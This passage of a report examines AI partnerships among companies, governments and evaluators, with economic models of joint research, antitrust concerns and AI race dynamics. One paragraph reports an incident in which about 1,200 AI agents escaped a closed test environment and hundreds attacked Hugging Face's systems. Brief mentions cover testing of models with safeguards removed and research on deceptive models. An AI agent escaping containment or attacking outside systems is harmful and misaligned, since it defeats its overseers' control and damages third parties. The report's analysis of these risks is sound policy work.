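# AI partnerships between companies, governments and research bodies: their forms, their incentives and their effect on risk

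## What AI partnerships are and what risks they are judged by

An AI partnership is an agreement in which organisations that build, supply, test or regulate artificial intelligence pool resources or accept common rules while staying independent. Such agreements now link competing companies. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had been working on safety for several weeks with two main rivals, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said there was ample precedent for such cooperation and pointed to the airline industry.

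All three companies are frontier developers, which train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They need compute, the chips and data centres that train and run the models. Compute is so expensive that OpenAI and Anthropic have taken money and computing capacity from larger technology companies. Governments seek partners for a different reason. They can test a model before its release only if the developer provides it.

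### Who joins, and what they pool

Partnerships between rival developers attract the most argument. The main standing example is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and dangerous capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now also want to found a self-regulatory body, through which an industry writes rules for its own members and checks that they follow them. They are modelling it on the authority that oversees US brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). They hope to launch it around the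 turn of the year and without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

Another kind of partnership is between an AI developer and its supplier of compute. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US agencies that enforce competition law, studied three of these partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. Together they had involved more than $20 billion of investment. All three suppliers also build their own AI models, so they can compete with the developers they supply.

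Agreements between companies and governments cover both testing and rules. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, tests models that developers submit voluntarily. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers frequently supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers see capabilities that the safeguards might otherwise hide.

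*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies that signed it have since agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Six governments and ten companies support a separate declaration, the Paris call, but the United States, China, Google and Meta have not signed it, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

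Developers also work with independent evaluators, such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), that test their models or review their safety practices. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed placing such evaluators inside frontier developers, with continuing access to internal systems and training, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised to do the same in a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI collaborating with Google and Anthropic to address AI safety*. University researchers and others outside the industry may need money or compute more than access, and the Frontier Model Forum has a fund for independent safety research.

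Partnerships differ in what the partners pool as well as in who the partners are. Felstead distinguishes seven forms of cooperation between developers, from swapping reports of near-misses to pausing development together. A coarser grouping has five categories: information, testing, money and compute, rules, and development itself. These categories differ in how much independence a company gives up. A company that warns a rival about a new kind of attack gives up very little. A company that accepts a common standard for releases gives others some influence over when it can sell its product. Pooling development would end competition between the partners, at least over their strongest models.

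Pooled development of that kind is still only a proposal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) considers a single global project in which the participating states would decide how to balance new capabilities against safety research. The project would need a level of coordination between states that may be unprecedented, and if it worked, it could become powerful relative to any one of them. OpenAI's charter contains a more modest version, in which OpenAI promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious project and help it if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI uses that term for systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

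| Who joins | What they pool | Example | What each party wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developers | Information | Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Each member: early warning of dangers that another member found first |
| Rival developers | Testing | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's public models, 2025 | Each company: a check by people who do not share its blind spots |
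| Rival developers | Rules | Planned standards body of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Founders: common safety standards without waiting for a law |
| Developer and supplier of compute | Money and compute | The three deals that the FTC studied | Developer: investment and discounted compute. Supplier: equity, a share of revenue, committed spending and technical knowledge |
| Company and government | Testing | CAISI's agreements of May 2026 | Government: knowledge of a model before release. Company: findings that help it improve the product |
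| Company and government | Rules | White House accord, September 2026 | Government: audits and internal controls. Companies, presumably: a voluntary code in place of a binding one |
| Company and independent evaluator | Testing | OpenAI's promise of "employee-like access" | Evaluator: a view of internal systems. Company: outside confirmation that the public may believe |
| Companies and outside researchers, including universities | Money | Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund | Researchers: funding. Companies: safety findings that all of them can use |
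| States | Development itself | Proposed global project | States: control over the pace of development and the share of effort that goes to safety |

### Four risks

A partnership can lower one risk while raising another, so it helps to consider four risks separately: accident and misuse, race pressure, concentration of capability, and shared failure.

Expert estimates exist for something close to the first three. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. For the risks within their expertise, the 272 participants estimated the chance of a catastrophe by late 2030, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. The results are averages of the participants' beliefs, not measured frequencies.

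**Accident and misuse.** An accident is harm that nobody intended, while misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system. The same capability often makes both possible. In the July 2026 accident that Holland & Knight describe, about 1,200 AI agents running OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, and hundreds attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. A criminal could deliberately use similar capabilities. People already use AI tools to find software vulnerabilities and write malicious code, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*. The Delphi panel put the chance of catastrophe at 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, two categories that overlap.

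**Race pressure** is the incentive to cut safety work because a rival may get there first. It is a collective action problem, because all the companies would be better off if all took care, but each expects to lose by being careful alone. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race shortens the time available for safety research and draws resources away from it. In the game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players responded to what their opponent had just done, and those who were behind leaned more towards the unsafe option. A laboratory game leaves out regulators, reputations and lawsuits, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is in a real company, but it suggests that the firm in second place may be the one to worry about. The Delphi panel's figure for competitive dynamics was 16.6%.

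**Concentration of capability.** This risk arises when few organisations hold the strongest models, or the compute and data needed to build them. The degree of concentration differs between models and chips. The OECD describes the market for models as highly oligopolistic, meaning that a few firms dominate it. Yet the number of developers offering the best combinations of quality and price rose from two to eight in three years, and a firm typically stays among them for only months. For chips, Felstead cites reports that TSMC has a near monopoly on manufacturing advanced semiconductors, and that ASML has a nearly total one on the machines that print them. A partnership that opens up models could therefore leave control of the scarcest inputs unchanged.

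The Delphi panel estimated an 18% chance of catastrophe from power centralization, a broader category that includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits. In a scenario where governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective measures, that estimate fell only to 11%, while the estimate for competitive dynamics fell to 7%. Saeri and colleagues caution that larger drops may partly reflect higher starting points, but that cannot explain the difference here, since power centralization started higher and fell less. The difference is modest, the intervals around the estimates are wide, and the experts may have had different measures in mind, but the result fits the idea that competitive racing is easier to reduce than concentrated power is to reverse.

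**Shared failure** occurs when one fault hits many organisations at once because they rely on the same supplier, test or standard. If five developers each write their own test for whether a model helps with biological weapons, a gap in one test can let one dangerous model through, but if all five use the same test, a gap in it can let through five. Developers that test each other's models can catch problems that one company's own tests miss, but not if they all use the same test. Similarly, an outage or a break-in at one cloud company can affect every developer that rents from it.

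A hypothetical case shows how these risks trade off. Suppose four companies build frontier models, and three of them, each with $5 billion in yearly revenue, set up a joint testing programme that costs each member $50 million a year. Within months, the testers find a way to extract instructions for a nerve agent from two of the models, and the companies fix both, which makes misuse harder. Large customers notice and begin to buy only from members. The fourth company has yearly revenue of $100 million, so membership would cost it half its revenue, compared with 1% for the others. It stops training its own models and resells a member's model instead.

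Nobody in this story acted in bad faith, and the public is safer from nerve agents, but three companies now share the market that four shared before. A fee in proportion to revenue would have cost the small firm $1 million and might have kept it in the market, so the loss came from how the partners designed the programme rather than from cooperation itself. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has made a similar complaint. According to The Straits Times, he accepts that AI needs guardrails but has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and he asks who gets to write the rules.

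### Why competition law distrusts agreements between rivals

Competition law, called antitrust law in the US, is based on a suspicion much like Gomez's. Customers benefit when companies compete on price and quality. Rivals that reach an agreement can stop competing and raise prices, hold back products or let innovation slow. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US statute on such agreements, therefore prohibits contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade".

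Felstead explains that courts usually apply one of two standards. Under the *per se* rule, they condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output more or less automatically. For most other agreements, they use the "rule of reason" and weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice of standard can matter a great deal, as with a pacing agreement, in which developers agree to slow the building or release of more capable models. Such an agreement may be meant to give safety research time to catch up, but a court could also see it as competitors agreeing to restrict output.

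Exchanging technical warnings raises fewer legal difficulties than exchanging plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, another legal analysis, distinguishes data about threats and defences from information about prices, output, customers or strategy. There is still disagreement over whether developers need an antitrust safe harbour, a legal rule that protects a defined kind of cooperation from liability. Amodei has asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, while OpenAI sees no need for one. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is wary of companies that want both new regulation and an exemption. In remarks quoted in The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, he said they were seeking "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge". Felstead has the opposite worry, that the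 mere possibility of a lawsuit may deter companies from lawful, useful cooperation.

### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can settle whether partnerships reduce these risks. Formal models show what follows from their assumptions. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), for example, works out how the level of danger affects whether two firms race or pause together, but no model can establish how great the danger actually is. Experiments can isolate a cause, though only in an artificial setting. Older research consortia involved real firms and money, but in industries where a mistake was unlikely to endanger the public at large. Official investigators can demand confidential documents, although the deals may change before the investigators publish their findings. Statistics and surveys show who receives compute or what experts believe, but rarely why. Legal analysis can establish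 what companies are allowed to do, which is a poor guide to what they will do. Case reports have the most detail about actual cooperation, but they often come from the participants, who choose what to disclose. Compliance studies check whether companies keep their promises, but a company can keep a promise that was too weak to improve safety.

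## Theory: when rivals gain from doing research together

Two competitors that plan their research together may do more of it or less than they would separately. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, showed that which happens depends on how much each firm would have learned from the other anyway. They wrote about research joint ventures, in which firms fund or carry out research together while still competing in the product market, and gave electronics and computing programmes in Europe, Japan and the United States as examples.

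### The model

Two firms make the same product. If they sell a total quantity Q, the price is P = a − bQ, so the price falls as output grows. A unit costs A to make before any research. Research by either firm lowers costs at both. If firm 1 does an amount x₁ and firm 2 an amount x₂, firm 1's unit cost is

A − x₁ − βx₂

The spillover β is the share of one firm's research gains that reaches its rival without payment. It ranges from 0, where nothing leaks, to 1, where everything does. An amount x of research costs each firm γx²/2, so doubling research quadruples its cost.

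The firms choose their research first and their output afterwards, but it is easier to solve the second step first. Each firm picks the output that earns it the most, given what the other produces. When both do so, firm 1 sells

q₁ = [(a − A) + (2 − β)x₁ + (2β − 1)x₂] / 3b

and earns bq₁², less what it spent on research.

The important term is (2β − 1)x₂, which determines how firm 2's research affects firm 1's sales. Research that lowers firm 2's unit cost by 1 lowers firm 1's by β. Firm 1's lower cost raises its sales and has a weight of two, while firm 2's lower cost makes it a stronger competitor, which reduces firm 1's sales and has a weight of one. Firm 1 therefore sells less because of its rival's research if less than half of the gain leaks, more if more than half leaks, and the same amount if exactly half leaks.

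Now take the research decision. A firm acting alone considers only its own profit, so it adds research until the extra profit equals the extra cost. With both firms doing the same amount x, that condition is

2(2 − β)[(a − A) + (1 + β)x] / 9b = γx

which rearranges to

x (alone) = (2 − β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β)]

Firms that set research jointly also count what each one's research does to the other. They add the two effects, (2 − β) + (2β − 1), and get 1 + β. Putting 1 + β where 2 − β stood gives

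x (joint) = (1 + β)(a − A) / [4.5bγ − (1 + β)²]

The two amounts are equal when 1 + β = 2 − β, so β = 0.5. Joint planning raises research when β is above 0.5 and cuts it when β is below 0.5. The table gives an example with a − A = 100, b = 1 and γ = 2.

| Spillover β | Research per firm: alone | Research per firm: joint | Total output: alone | Total output: joint research | Profit per firm: alone | Profit per firm: joint research |
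|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26.3 | 15.9 | 87.7 | 79.4 | 1,231 | 1,323 |
| 0.5 | 22.2 | 22.2 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 1,481 | 1,481 |
| 0.8 | 17.5 | 31.3 | 87.7 | 104.2 | 1,616 | 1,736 |

When little of a firm's research leaks to its rival, much of that research aims to take the rival's customers. Firms that plan together cut this research because their efforts partly cancel out, and customers get less output at a higher price. When most of the research leaks, a firm acting alone holds back because its rival gets much of the benefit, and joint planning removes that concern.

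Profits rise by about 7% in both cases. Firms can never earn less by cooperating, since they could always choose the amounts they would have chosen separately. So companies' interest in cooperating on research is no evidence that cooperation will produce more of it.

If the firms merged fully, at β = 0.8 they would do even more research, 37.8 each, because they would keep more of the gain. But they would sell only 84.0 units, fewer than if they had never cooperated. Customers therefore do best when cooperation stops at research, and whether it does stop there has to be tested with experiments and case histories. At low spillovers, firms do the most research when they act alone, as d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) confirmed in an erratum to *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers* that corrected a reversed inequality in the original.

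### Sharing results without sharing the budget

Firms can also share their findings while each still sets its own research budget. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992), in *Research Joint Ventures and R&D Cartels*, found that this arrangement slows technical progress and raises prices compared with no cooperation. The combined benefit to consumers and producers was greatest when firms shared their findings and set their research budgets jointly. This held in every case where firms competed on quantity and in most cases where they competed on price.

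The numbers above show why. When β = 0.2 and each firm acts alone, each does 26.3 of research, and unit costs fall by 31.6, including the gain from the other firm's leaked research. If the firms agree to share everything, β rises to 1, and each cuts its research to 14.3 because it can use the other's. Unit costs then fall by only 28.6. If they also set their budgets jointly, research rises to 40 each and unit costs fall by 80.

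The Frontier Model Forum's information agreement commits companies to share information but creates no joint budget. It probably does little to discourage research, because a company often learns of new attacks by running its service and would do so even without a duty to share them. A promise to share the results of expensive research would be more likely to discourage that research.

Several competing research ventures can be better than one that includes the whole industry. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, found that in some circumstances prices were lower with several ventures than with one, and that in those cases exactly two worked best.

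### What follows for AI safety

None of these models was written about AI, so applying them to it requires assumptions. Suppose, for illustration, that safety knowledge spills over widely, at β = 0.8, and capability knowledge much less, at β = 0.2. A joint safety programme would then raise safety research by 78%, while a joint capability programme would cut capability research by 40%. This is a reasonable argument for partnerships that cover safety but not capabilities.

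Someone worried about race pressure might welcome the 40% cut too. It is a loss in the model only because welfare there includes the gains of customers and firms but not the harm from accidents.

The assumption about spillovers has some support in d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's erratum, which notes that general, early-stage research is harder to keep private than work on a specific product. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that safety research leaks because it consists mostly of ideas and algorithms rather than equipment. But the same is true of capability research, so the two may differ little in how much they leak.

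Companies can also keep safety work secret. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) list several reasons to do so: a method may also make models more capable, a rival may benefit from it, or an attacker may learn which safeguards to get around. Secrecy for any of these reasons lowers the spillover that would make cooperation worthwhile.

A more serious difficulty is that much safety work also improves the product. Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. The largest group, 39%, concerned better use of human feedback in training. Researchers first developed that technique for safety, but it also makes chatbots more helpful. Similarly, Trout argues that whichever company stops its models from producing invented facts gains a large advantage over the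 others. Competition already gives companies a reason to fund such work. If a company can keep its methods to itself, the low-spillover row of the table applies, and rivals who planned the work together would do less of it.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) reaches a similar result in an economic model of AI. Several competing firms rent a language model from one provider, and accidents such as bad advice add to their costs. Each firm can pay for extra safety training that helps only itself. The firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, because a safer model wins customers from rivals. The provider may spend too little, because its safety work helps every firm but it recovers only part of that value when bargaining over fees. On this account, joint funding makes sense for safety work on the shared language model, while each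 firm's own adjustments are better left to competition.

Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and those are where the comparison with cost-cutting breaks down. Work against a rare disaster does not make a product cheaper or noticeably better, so it brings in few customers. Delaney and colleagues found one paper on deliberately building small deceptive models in order to study them, none on the dangers of AI systems interacting, and two on systems that are safe by design. They did not expect company incentives in these areas to grow much. Their count is now more than two years old, but the reasoning still seems right. Trout also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. Fewer of them chose "much more" when the examples of such research included everyday harms like bias, which suggests that they saw the worst neglect in catastrophic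 risks. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, and argues for compulsory insurance.)

Joint planning would only partly help here. It would make each firm count the benefit to its partners, but most victims of a catastrophe would be neither partners nor customers, so three companies maximising their combined profit could still spend far less than the public would want. The partners may also share a reason to avoid some research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial incentives may stop companies from studying or publicising findings that would hurt sales or invite regulation. Pooling budgets does not remove that incentive if all the partners sell similar chatbots.

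Safety research may reduce risk less than hoped if it leads competing laboratories to speed up. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) finds this effect in a calibrated model of a race. When each unit of effort produces more safety, the laboratories raise the share of their resources going into research from 50% to 61%, and the modelled risk of catastrophe falls only to 66%. Safety research still lowers risk in the model, but the result suggests that sharing safety methods works better alongside some limit on speed.

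### Free-riding and shared blame

Firms can do too little research even when they do not compete. *Game of Variable Contributions to the Common Good under Uncertainty* (2019) describes two firms in separate markets that need the same technology. Each receives the same reward whichever of them develops it, so each would rather the other did the work. This is free-riding, benefiting from a shared good while leaving others to provide it.

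Suppose a reliable way to detect deceptive models would cost $60 million to develop and be worth $50 million to each of three companies. No company would pay for it alone, although it would be worth $150 million to the three together. Splitting the cost equally solves the problem if all three agree, but each would do better if the other two paid $30 million each and it paid nothing. Selling the method afterwards is only a partial remedy because, as Katz (1990) points out, an inventor can rarely charge every buyer the full value of a discovery, even with perfect patent protection.

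Accidents give companies a stronger reason to care about what their rivals do. After Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal released poisonous gas in 1984, other chemical companies also faced the threat of losses and tighter regulation. Share prices of firms with related operations fell after successive accidents, according to the Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* describes an industry's reputation as increasingly a "weak link" good, meaning it depends on the worst performer. A careful company then gains little from becoming more careful, and may do better to spend the money on improving the least careful firm or pushing it out of the industry.

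After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the owners of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades their operators. Trout considers it an unusually effective case of self-regulation. The owners had been obliged since 1975 to help cover one another's losses from a major accident, but this shared financial interest was apparently not enough to make them create the institute until a disaster made the risk vivid.

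The same shared interest can also lead companies to keep quiet. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the manufacturer, damaging information about both began to come out, and other plant owners pressed them to settle. Shared reputation can improve safety only if outsiders can find out what went wrong. A benefit to the industry also doesn't prove a benefit to the public. Barnett and King report that researchers studying several well-known self-regulatory bodies found gains for firms but no evidence that members did less harm.

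Companies would have some reason to consult one another even if none of them cared about profit. Suppose five developers each judge independently whether a dangerous system is safe to release, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly deciding that it is. The chance that at least one releases it is about 23%. Trout discusses this problem, which is usually called the unilateralist's curse. Sharing evidence before release could reduce it, but with some risk that the developers all make the same mistake.

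### Rules as a shield and as a weapon

An industry can also cooperate to head off regulation. Rules that companies write themselves are likely to be cheaper for them, and having such rules makes it easier to argue that a law is unnecessary. It is hard to tell how much this motivates today's AI companies. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with federal oversight, but the body that the companies are now planning would begin without it. But OpenAI's Chris Lehane has said that industry standards would "complement — not replace" mandatory federal safeguards, as Hindustan Times reported. According to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026), OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require developers to submit new models to independent evaluators.

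A firm may support a law out of self-interest if the law costs its competitors more. Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, explained why raising competitors' costs can be a better way to hurt them than selling below cost. A large firm that sells below cost to drive out a small one loses money on every sale in the hope of charging more later, whereas a firm that raises its rival's costs can profit at once, even if the rival survives. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard, which may exclude rivals while costing the dominant firm almost nothing.

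Their condition for this to pay is that the price must rise by more than the large firm's own average cost. If the large firm keeps its output constant, the price rises by

m / [1 + e / ((1 − s)f)]

where m is the increase in the small firms' cost of making one more unit, s is the large firm's market share, and e and f measure how strongly customers' demand and the small firms' supply respond to price. Suppose the large firm has two-thirds of the market, e is 1 and f is 2. A standard that adds $10 to the small firms' cost per unit then raises the price by $4. If it adds only $1 to the large firm's average cost, the large firm makes $3 more on each unit while its rivals are worse off.

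Most of the cost of testing an AI model is different, because a developer pays it once per model, however many customers the model has. Such a fixed cost does not affect prices until a small developer gives up or decides not to start, as in the hypothetical $50 million testing programme described earlier. The effect on competition may therefore be invisible at first and then large. *Raising rivals' fixed costs*, by Hviid and Olczak, extended the theory to fixed costs, which earlier work had mostly ignored.

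A standard can be expensive without being an attack on small firms. Salop and Scheffman acknowledge that customers can gain even at a higher price if the measure makes the product worth more to them, and a test that keeps nerve-agent recipes out of chatbots also benefits people who never buy a chatbot. A standard is harder to defend if it raises small developers' costs without improving safety, for example by requiring paperwork that only a large legal department can handle. Its proposer's motives matter less and are much harder to establish.

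### Why a supplier of compute buys a stake

A developer could rent compute from a cloud company by the hour. That works while either side can easily go elsewhere, but less well once one of them has made a specific investment, meaning one that is worth more inside the relationship than outside it. The other side can then demand better terms, because its partner would lose by leaving. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, used this problem, known as hold-up, to explain why some firms merge with their suppliers.

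A well-known example of the hold-up problem involves Fisher Body, which made car bodies for General Motors. Fisher needed stamping machines and dies that fitted General Motors' cars. Once Fisher had bought them, General Motors could have threatened to buy less unless Fisher lowered its prices. In 1919 the two companies signed a long-term exclusive contract, which *Vertical Integration as Organizational Ownership* explains as a way to avoid hold-up without a merger. Historians have since disputed the standard account, so the case is more useful as an illustration of the theory than as evidence for it.

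In AI, either partner can face this danger. Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on a data centre designed around one developer's needs, expecting $12 billion in payments. Other customers would pay only $7 billion for the same building. Once it is built, the developer could insist on paying little more than $7 billion, and the cloud company would have to accept a loss of almost $3 billion. If the cloud company foresaw this, it might never build the data centre. The developer may also spend years adapting its software to the supplier's chips. If moving to another supplier would cost $1 billion, the supplier could raise its charges by nearly that much before the developer left.

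A long contract with committed spending protects the cloud company, and fixed prices protect the developer. But the two companies can't foresee every new chip or every change in how developers train models, so equity helps where the contract falls short. If the cloud company owns 20% of the developer, each extra $1 billion it extracts from the developer lowers the value of its stake by about $200 million. This weakens its incentive to exploit the developer but doesn't remove it. The stake does less to restrain the developer, whose other shareholders would still keep 80% of anything it extracted from the cloud company.

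Hold-up cannot fully explain these deals. When compute is scarce, a cloud company can quickly rent an ordinary data centre to someone else, so it loses little if a developer leaves. Equity may then be a way for a developer short of cash to pay for compute, or for a supplier to gain influence and a share of future profits. The theory fits best where the chips or buildings are unusual, or where the developer would find it slow and costly to move. But the same commitments that make a supplier willing to build also make it harder for the developer to switch to a competitor.

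## Theory: AI races, and whether one joint project would be safer

In the models of research cooperation, the worst a company can do is too little research. A company racing to build powerful AI can also take too little care, and its mistake may then harm everyone. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes this problem with a small mathematical game. The game leaves out a great deal, but we can use it to work out how different partnerships would change the danger.

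### The race model

In a simple model of an AI race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c (its skill and resources) and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

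A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, the loss a team feels when another wins. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if its rival won has high enmity, even if the two companies are on good terms.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by Δ, and suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the team behind lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e), the chance of a good outcome times the value of a rival's success. It can instead overtake by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. That is then its chance of success, and so also the value of overtaking. The two options are equally good when

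s − Δ = s(1 − e)

which gives s = Δ/e. If the leader were more careful than this, its rival would overtake. If it were less careful, it would add risk without gaining anything, since it already wins. The leader therefore chooses

s = min(1, Δ/e)

Armstrong and colleagues give the same result but omit the intermediate step. If Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70%. If e is 0.5, safety doubles to 0.6 and the risk falls to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, there is no risk.

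The leader takes risks only because, if it were more careful, the second-place team would overtake it. So the second-place team's enmity is what matters here.

### How a partnership changes the race

A partnership can lower enmity by giving rivals a stake in each other's success. Suppose e = 1 and the two teams agree that the winner will give the loser a quarter of its prize. Losing is then worth a third as much as winning, so e falls to two-thirds, and at Δ = 0.3 the risk falls from 70% to 55%. The winner would have to give about 41% to remove the risk completely. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the race model to a related idea, in which developers promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits from AI. This promise lowers enmity only if the rivals, or people they care about, benefit.

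A one-way stake, such as Google's investment in Anthropic, reduces the investor's loss if the other company wins. In the model, this makes the race safer while the investor is behind but not while it is ahead.

Sharing capability knowledge with the team that is behind narrows the gap. If Δ shrinks from 0.3 to 0.1 while e stays at 1, the risk rises from 70% to 90%. Armstrong and colleagues list shared technologies and discoveries among the ways to reduce enmity, but under the formula such sharing can still raise the risk. If it halves e to 0.5 and also cuts Δ to 0.1, the risk rises from 70% to 80%.

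Sharing safety methods works differently, because it reduces the speed a team loses by being careful. Suppose a new method halves that loss, so that a team's score is c − s/2. The team behind must now give up twice as much safety to overtake, so the leader can be twice as careful. At Δ = 0.3 and e = 1, the risk falls from 70% to 40%, the same fall as when enmity halved. Armstrong and colleagues thought that people could do little about how much safety slows a team, because the technology largely determines it, but a successful joint safety programme would be an exception.

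The effect of a merger depends on which teams merge. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.6, with full enmity between them. The leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team, so the risk is 70%. If the leader absorbs the second team and gets no stronger, its lead over the remaining rival is 0.4 and the risk falls to 60%. But if the two weaker teams merge and reach 0.9, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%.

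All these results assume a single finish line and a large reward for crossing it first. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, point out that latecomers can often learn from the leader's research and do better in the end. They add that AI development may be a perpetual race, in which companies keep trying to stay ahead and none wins permanently. If being first is worth less than these results assume, companies have less to gain by cutting corners.

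### How many teams race, and how much they know

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the average risk when chance determines each team's capability, anywhere between 0 and a maximum μ. A high μ means that skill matters more than willingness to take risks. With μ = 2, their formulas give these risks of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every team's |
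|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous. More surprisingly, more knowledge usually does too. A leader that can see a rival close behind takes more risks, whereas if teams know only their own capability, mainly the weak ones take big risks, and they seldom win. But when μ and enmity are both low, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and μ is high, extra teams reduce the risk, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

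Taken at face value, the result on information is an argument against letting outsiders report on what companies have built. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* points the other way. In its model, two firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible only when the more advanced firm gets ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold rises at a steady speed g, where 1 is the fastest that a firm can develop. Let α measure how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it. The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is, expressed as a rate of disaster:

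- below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep holding back together;
- between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other;
- above (1 − g)α, holding back can last, and racing at all times is no longer an equilibrium, meaning that a firm could do better by slowing down.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up so that g = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a firm that stays level with safety gives up less growth. Faster safety progress also makes racing somewhat less dangerous, which weakens the reason for restraint, but the lower cutoffs outweigh this effect. Joint safety research could therefore make restraint easier as well as making models safer.

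Secrecy undermines that restraint. If a firm can hide its progress until it releases a model, it can race until then and keep the lead it gains. At intermediate levels of danger, firms hold back only if this period of secrecy is short enough. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that an evaluator inside the company, such as METR, could shorten it.

The two papers disagree because firms can use information about their rivals differently in each. In the 2013 game each team decides once, so learning that a rival is close only gives it a reason to take more risk. In the newer paper firms decide repeatedly, so each can hold back on condition that the other does too, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Real companies decide repeatedly, so the newer result seems the better guide, provided that they can respond before a hidden lead becomes decisive.

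*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* argues that complete openness could remove the race. If every laboratory published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead by working faster, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Sharing only a few results with the team behind brings the rivals closer but still leaves them something to race for. Actual publication also falls short of the ideal because it comes late, companies keep some work private, and foreign competitors can read it too.

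### When separate companies hold back

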